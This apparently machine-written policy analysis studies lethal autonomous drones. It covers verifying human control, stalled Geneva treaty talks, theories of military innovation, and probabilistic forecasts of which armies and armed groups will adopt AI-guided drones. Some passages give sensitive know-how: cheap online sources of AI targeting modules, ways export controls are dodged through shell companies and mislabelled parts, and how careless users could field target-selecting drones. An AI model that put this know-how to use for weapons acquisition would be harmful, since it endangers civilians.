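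Records of each attack would be more useful. The crew's computer could store the picture the operator saw, the time of the confirmation and the operator's identity. To guard against later forgery, the army could compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit the code with a neutral body the same day. Investigators could later check the file against that code. But the fingerprint shows only that nobody changed the record afterwards, not that the record was honest or that the army made one for every attack, and it reveals nothing about a drone's last minutes without a link. States also deleted traceability, the principle behind such records, from the September report.

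Investigators might instead look at the pattern of strikes. If a unit with ten operators hits 200 targets in one minute, each operator had an average of three seconds per target. If a careful look takes 15 seconds, they could have carefully checked only 40 targets in that time. This method needs no access to code, but it needs a good count of operators and works only against armies that attack on a large scale. A few self-targeting drones among thousands of piloted ones would go unnoticed.

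A rule requiring a working link on every attack drone would be easier to check, as the V2U's missing modem showed, but a link proves only that a person could have intervened. The rule would also forbid a drone with terminal guidance from finishing its attack on a target its pilot chose before jamming cut the signal.

States could also adopt the rule even though they cannot verify it. The CCW has no inspectors, and the ban on blinding lasers has held without them. States also forbid killing prisoners, and sometimes punish soldiers who do, though no one can check in advance that soldiers will obey. Unverifiable rules work best when breaking them brings little advantage. Killing prisoners seldom wins battles, but skipping human approval may let a drone strike despite jamming. Weak verification is therefore a more serious objection to a ban between Russia and Ukraine than to a ban among states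 at peace.

### Slowness or refusal

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains the result by quoting Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who said after the conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The dates seem to support him. Leaving aside the automatic guns on ships, the first combat use of an autonomous weapon was in Libya in 2020, near Bakhmut in 2024 or by the V2U in 2025, depending on which report one accepts. These weapons have no single inventor, no armed force has announced adopting one, and the Bakhmut drones seem to have needed little money or reorganisation. By December 2026 the treaty lag, counted from first combat use, was already between 19 months and almost seven years, and under the new mandate it is unlikely to end before late 2028.

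The talks failed even though they had enough time and a usable text. Forty-two states thought the draft was good enough in 2025, and the experts finished their report on schedule. On the last night of the talks in November, delegates spent hours removing words that Russia would not accept, and extra days would have led to more cuts. The landmine and cluster munition treaties each took little more than a year once the unwilling states were no longer taking part.

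The United States and Russia already opposed a ban in 2021, before Ukrainian workshops had built FPV drones in any number, so the speed of wartime invention cannot have caused their opposition. It may have hardened it, since both now have more to give up. The group of states that openly oppose a ban looks smaller than in 2021, when it also included Britain, India and Israel. Some of the others may simply have stayed quiet, because they have no need to veto a treaty they dislike when Russia will.

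States that want a rule still have reason to move quickly. A treaty outside the CCW could be ready by 2028 if negotiations began next year, and the longer these states wait, the more armies will have guided drones in service and a reason to stay out. Such a treaty would not restrain Russia or the United States. If it followed the model of the landmine treaty, Ukraine would have to either stay out too or give up a weapon that Russia kept.

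## Who can copy which kind of autonomy: a forecast

The Geneva talks are unlikely to produce a binding rule before late 2028, so until then the spread of autonomous weapons depends mostly on which armies and armed groups can use them. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory holds that money and organisational flexibility largely decide this. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli dispute one of his main tests. In 2016 they also forecast that drone warfare would spread slowly.

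### How the theory did on its own cases

Horowitz's three cases about states support the theory fairly well. Most navies countered the aircraft carrier instead of copying it. In the naval race before the First World War, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz separates the battle fleet of dreadnoughts from the "flotilla" of torpedo boats and submarines, and finds that the battle fleet spread as the theory predicts. The high cost of nuclear weapons kept most states out, but a government can pay for a bomb programme gradually and still end up with a powerful weapon. However, Horowitz knew how each case had ended when he chose it, and all three innovations were expensive, so they offer little guidance on a $400 drone.

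Suicide bombing is closer to drones, because it is cheap and armed groups use it. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz (2010) tested the theory on 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which had adopted the tactic, and found that more recently founded groups were more likely to adopt it. He also stresses links between groups. Al-Qaeda, for example, learned the tactic from Hezbollah.

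Horowitz used a group's age to measure its flexibility. In *Authors' Response*, Gilli and Gilli argue that size fits the theory better, because some of the management research behind it describes large firms, rather than old ones, as struggling with disruptive change. Horowitz also calculated age oddly, subtracting the founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and dissolved a year later counted as 23 years old.

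By the Gillis' account, Horowitz replied that his theory depended on whether a group had started before or after suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s, not on its size. He also called their size categories too coarse, since one covered groups of 100 to 1,000 members. The Gillis answered that in a footnote to his own article he had proposed size as a factor and regretted the lack of data. When they collected the data, size made no difference in some models, and in others larger groups were more likely to adopt, the opposite of what they had expected from the theory. Horowitz's retest gave similar results. Size may therefore be the better measure, but the results still did not support the theory.

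The Gillis' objection about motive weakens the theory more. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so some young groups may have formed to carry out suicide attacks. Groups that never adopted the tactic may not have needed it. As a rough measure of need, the Gillis used the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Once they included it, the theory's main variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that most suicide bombers attack fixed targets, so armoured vehicles are a poor measure of need. In an exchange on the website of CNAS (2010), a Washington think tank, he had already treated it as an open question whether there was enough evidence to observe these constraints inside terrorist groups.

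A forecast about drones therefore has to consider need as well as capacity. An army whose enemy has no jammers gains little from guidance that resists jamming, however flexible the army is.

### The 2016 forecast that drones would spread slowly

Gilli and Gilli (2016) based their forecast on the support that large drones need. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, they estimated that a single Reaper or Global Hawk takes 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, and that a military communications satellite programme costs billions of dollars. They concluded in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) that "only the most advanced and wealthiest countries" would field drones able to shift the global balance of power. They also thought that mortars and car bombs gave armed groups much better value, and that drones would not promote regional instability.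 In *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (January 2016), Hammes forecast instead that small, smart and cheap weapons would give minor powers, and even individuals, capabilities that only major powers had possessed.

Hammes was closer to the truth about armed groups. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, counts 469 armed groups that attacked with drones at least once in five years. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. For Colombia, the Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia* gives ACLED's counts of 38 attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, and the defence ministry's counts of 61 and 333. These groups also had access to mortars and car bombs, so they evidently saw an advantage in drones that the Gillis had missed.

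The Gillis also underestimated how much foreign suppliers can help a poor army. Sudan's army gets drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, gets it through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, seven times as many as the year before. The number of attacks rose by only 81 percent, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people.

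The strict version of the forecast has held, since no poor state or armed group has used drones to change the global balance of power. The Gillis were also right that owning drones differs from being able to fight with them. Resistance groups in Myanmar used cheap drones to win unprecedented victories over the army, but the army is now gaining ground, according to War on the Rocks. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) still described air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding.

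The main error in forecasts based on the Reaper was to treat all drones as one innovation. Those forecasts could not apply to FPV drones, which need no satellite and no staff of hundreds. It is easy to make the same mistake with autonomy.

### Four things that can spread

According to *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz rates how much organisational capital an innovation requires by how much its first user had. His rating therefore depends on who happened to use it first. The ratings here are based instead on what users have had to buy and change.

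| What spreads | Cost | Reorganisation | What the theory then predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted FPV drones | Low: a few hundred dollars each, from hobby parts | Moderate: pilots, workshops, bomb makers, scouts | Wide spread, with large differences in skill |
| Modules that finish an attack on a target a person chose | Low: $50 to $150 in Ukraine | Low for a force that already flies FPV drones | Fast, wide spread and little lasting advantage |
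| Drones that search an area and choose targets themselves | Low for the hardware; high if the user tests it properly | Low for a careless user, high for a careful one | Careless users adopt before careful ones |
| The organisation that keeps drones and software up to date | Moderate to high: engineers, footage, steady orders | High | Halting spread, with rich armies at peace often behind |

**Piloted FPV drones** have spread furthest. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, studied 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven West and Central African countries since September 2023. On 11 March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group in Mali, sent about 25 drones with 18 pilots against a camp at Gao airport. Using Ukrainian training data, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack required 180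 practice drones and some 8,600 hours of training, or about twelve working weeks for each pilot. At $400 apiece, all 205 drones would have cost about $82,000. That is a small sum for a group that controls territory, but the training was a substantial commitment, which is why reorganisation rates higher than cost as an obstacle. Satellite images from the day after the attack show no major damage.

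The FLA also provides a small test of Horowitz's theory. Its main ally, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, made the region's first drone strike in September 2023, ten months before the separatists' first. The FLA then advanced faster, adopting armour-piercing warheads in June 2025 and fibre-optic drones in July, while JNIM has shown no new capability for over a year. This fits Horowitz's expectation that younger groups adapt faster, since JNIM dates from 2017 and the FLA took its present name only in late 2024. But many Tuareg separatists are veterans of much older rebellions, which illustrates the Gillises' objection to how a group's age is measured. JNIM may also have had less reason to change. It mostly drops bombs from reusable drones, and it still attacks more often than any other group in the region.

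Fewer groups may be starting to use drones each year. Of ACLED's 469 groups, 58 made their first drone attack in 2025, compared with an average of about 100 a year over the previous four years. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because groups that already had drones when the five-year period began could count as newcomers in its first year. Still, growth now seems to come more from existing users attacking more often than from new ones joining.

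**Guidance modules** have spread among states and their suppliers, mostly for Ukraine so far. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale AI targeting on Ukraine's FPV drones to 2025 and on its longer-range drones to 2026. *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026) reports that the German-American company Auterion and the Ukrainian company Airlogix have started production near Munich of more than 5,000 long-range attack drones with AI that resists jamming. Germany is paying about €300 million, or up to €60,000 per drone. *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Auterion also plans to mass-produce drones in Germany with SkyFall, another Ukrainian firm. Factories that supply Ukraine can later supply European armies too.

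Armed groups can buy similar modules online. OODA Loop's *Low-Cost Drone Add-Ons From China* reports that researchers at the security firm Red Balloon found Chinese shopping sites such as Temu and AliExpress selling AI guidance modules that recognise people and vehicles. There is no firm evidence yet that a group in Africa or Latin America has used one. Lyammouri and Milnes describe FLA pilots "adjusting the lock" to hit a moving target a second time, but they attribute this to the pilots' skill and mention no module.

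**Drones that choose their own targets** have barely appeared outside Ukraine and Russia. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone did so within boundaries people had mapped. Sweden is not at war, so this was presumably a trial. A careful army using such a drone would also set boundaries in advance. People flew all 25 drones at Gao, so they were not autonomous weapons, though reports called them a swarm.

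Choussat (2026) writes that drones still need a pilot to recognise an enemy among friends, and that drones for indiscriminate killing are easier to design than drones for precise battle. A careful army has to test the software on its own vehicles, keep its troops out of the search area and train commanders to plan around both. A group that doesn't mind whom it hits can skip these steps and load a free program that already recognises the general shape of a person or a lorry.

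**The organisation behind the drones** is the hardest to copy. Ukraine built 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drones in Modern Warfare*. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon institution, reports that Ukraine has also put drones into its whole force, and that some commanders want flying them to be as basic a skill as shooting a rifle. The Carnegie Endowment expects armies that face no existential threat to struggle to adopt military AI quickly. But a country can buy part of this organisation. Ukraine opened formal arms exports on 27 April 2026, and *Ukraine's Drone Economy*, from the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, describes ten-year agreements with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar that combine drones and air defence with pilot training and doctrine.

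### How hardware and skill travel

The skill has probably spread more through people than through documents. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to the FLA's spokesman, Ukrainians trained the group's members for 30 days outside Mali in 2023. The group carried out its first strike about ten months later. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took part in its operations, and Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region. If the spokesman is right, a month of training started a drone force that helped seize parts of the town of Kidal in April 2026. It is unclear how much the drones contributed, because the FLA's footage from Kidal shows only four strikes.

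Islamic State has sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its West African branches, according to UN experts. Some of the attackers at Niamey airport in Niger in January 2026 spoke Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region. ACLED's *Reported drone use in Niamey airport attack* cites this as a possible sign that a more experienced branch had helped. In Somalia, al-Shabaab and the local Islamic State branch are working with Yemen's Houthis on drones, according to ADF Magazine, which is published by the US military's Africa Command.

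Returning fighters get more attention than the evidence supports. In 2025 Ukrainian counterintelligence was reportedly investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones, and GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) describes the cartels as learning from that war. But Kempkey and colleagues point out that the cartels' drone attacks had multiplied before those reports. They also judge that only human skill, not AI knowledge, has been transferred so far. A ceasefire would increase the number of fighters who could pass on their skills, because many thousands of trained pilots would need other work.

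Software spreads very easily. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) note that Ukrainian companies build attack drones on Betaflight, a free flight-control program written for hobbyists, and that Islamic State has used open-source ground-control software for almost a decade. They want researchers to assess risks before publishing and limit access to the most dangerous work. This could slow the release of new target-selection software, but nobody can recall programs that thousands of people have already downloaded. Ukraine controls its combat footage more tightly and does not let foreign partners take the videos with them.

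Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange weapons as well as ideas, though details are scarce. Kempkey and colleagues describe a working exchange of knowledge among these three and China. The clearest example is the Iranian-designed Shahed drone, and Iran could now receive Russia's improvements to it in return. War on the Rocks reports that the Houthis attack ships with Shahed-type drones, including versions they build themselves. North Korean soldiers who fought in Russia's Kursk region also faced Ukrainian FPV drones.

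The fibre-optic drone gives a rough measure of how fast a useful design spreads through all these channels. Russia used it widely in 2024. The FLA had it by July 2025, and Fenix Insight's *Fibre-optic and modified fuzing for Hezbollah FPV OWA-UAVs* (2026) reports a cable reel on at least one drone attributed to Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese group, in April 2026. Copying therefore took one to two years. Both groups chose to counter jamming with a cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact.

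### Why export controls catch so little

According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, no binding instrument governs armed drones, and existing arrangements cover only parts of the problem. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting states, focuses on weapons that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An FPV drone carries a few kilograms for perhaps 20 kilometres.

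Controls on parts cover the right items but don't reliably keep them out of Russian drones. China forbids its companies to sell dual-use goods to military users. For Nordsint's investigation into Russian drones, *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026), a journalist posed as a Russian military contractor and approached Harxon, a Chinese maker of satellite-navigation antennas. Harxon admitted working with Russia's Geran factory and let the journalist order a large shipment of jam-resistant antennas through a shell company. It exports the antennas as agricultural components. Ukrainian intelligence has also found US-made Nvidia computing modules in several types of Russian drone despite American controls, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules*.

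Such controls probably raise prices and cause delays for an army that needs tens of thousands of modules a month, but they hardly affect a group that needs fifty and can order them as farm or hobby equipment.

### What slows copying

Encryption makes a product harder to copy, but it does less to protect the idea. The Ukrainian firm Abto Software ships its targeting module with encrypted USB drives that need a key, according to its *AI-powered module for autonomous FPV last-mile navigation*. An enemy who recovers the module cannot simply copy the program. But the module works on drones that run the free Betaflight software, and a competent programmer could write a simpler tracker for them.

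The lack of local training data is a stronger obstacle, but only for some targets. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) reports that the guidance software of one Ukrainian interceptor required over 10,000 videos of Shaheds. A Shahed looks much the same over Riyadh as over Kyiv, so the Gulf states can buy that software and use it almost unchanged. Software trained on Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields would do much worse against pickup trucks and motorcycles in the Sahel, and nobody there has a comparable archive of videos. Autonomy should therefore spread faster in air defence than in attacks on ground targets.

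Armed groups are also short of drones. Lyammouri and Milnes judge that this shortage, rather than a lack of skill, now prevents the Sahel's groups from making more damaging attacks, because large numbers require an industry or a state sponsor. Each drone is cheap, but smugglers have to bring it across the desert. A guidance module that raises the share of drones that hit their targets is worth more to a group with fifty drones than to one with fifty thousand, so scarcity may push these groups towards guidance.

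Armed groups in the Sahel have a reason to wait before adopting fibre-optic cables and guidance software, because the defences they face are weak. Defenders tried to stop the drones in only ten of the 245 cases. If nobody jams the link, a pilot needs software for the last 500 metres only to make up for a lack of skill. If Sahelian armies buy jammers, demand for cables and guidance will grow.

Rich states at peace face a different obstacle, the cost of avoiding Chinese parts and paying Western wages. Taiwan paid more than $1 million each for 291 American Altius drones, including training and support, while Russia builds Shahed-type drones for $35,000 to $60,000, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Revolution Is Forcing Europe to Rethink the Economics of War*. The drones differ, but quality and training alone cannot explain a gap of at least 16 times.

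### Forecasts to the end of 2029

The probabilities below are rough judgements. The order in which things should spread comes from the theory, and most of the dates come from need and recent copying times. "Self-choosing drones" here means autonomous weapons that search an area with cameras and select vehicles or people on the ground, not older weapons that home in on radar signals.

| Forecast | Probability | Reason | What would prove it wrong |
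|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 armed groups make their first drone attack during 2027 | 80% | 58 did so in 2025, though the pace seems to be slowing | ACLED counts fewer than 40 |
| By the end of 2027, investigators publish an examination of a guidance module from an armed group's drone outside the war in Ukraine | 70% | Shops already sell modules, and fibre-optic drones took one to two years to spread | UN panels and weapons researchers publish none by then |
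| By the end of 2028, at least ten states besides Ukraine and Russia have bought attack drones with terminal guidance for under $10,000 each | 80% | The modules need little training, and Ukrainian firms are now exporting | Contracts and official announcements show fewer than ten |
| By the end of 2028, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or Qatar fields interceptor drones that attack without a person confirming each target | 50% | The targets carry nobody, and Ukrainian training data fit them | All three still require confirmation, or field no such interceptors |
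| No state besides Russia and Ukraine uses self-choosing drones in combat before the end of 2027, as far as public evidence shows | 75% | Most armies can use pilots, and careful testing takes years | A government admits it, or examined wreckage shows it |
| By the end of 2029, an armed group attacks with self-choosing drones | 55% | A careless user needs only cheap parts and free software | No investigator has confirmed a case by then |
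| At the end of 2028, at most three states besides Ukraine and Russia update the recognition software on their frontline drones every month | 80% | This requires fresh footage, engineers and units that report back | Audits or ministries describe monthly updates in four or more |
| No multilateral export-control regime lists AI guidance modules for small drones before the end of 2028 | 90% | The main regime for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, needs consensus, and Russia is a member | A regime publishes a control list that names them |

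The two forecasts about drones that choose their own targets are the hardest to check. A drone without a link to an operator leaves few records, so a state or an armed group could use one without investigators ever confirming it. Claims from manufacturers or the group itself should not count as confirmation, because both have reasons to exaggerate.

A ceasefire in Ukraine would change several of these estimates. Pilots would look for work abroad, and hundreds of manufacturers would lose their largest customer and try harder to export. If the ceasefire came before mid-2027, the chance that investigators find a guidance module in an armed group's hands by the end of that year would be closer to 80 percent. Ukraine and Russia, however, would probably update their own frontline software less often, because they would no longer have new combat footage every day.
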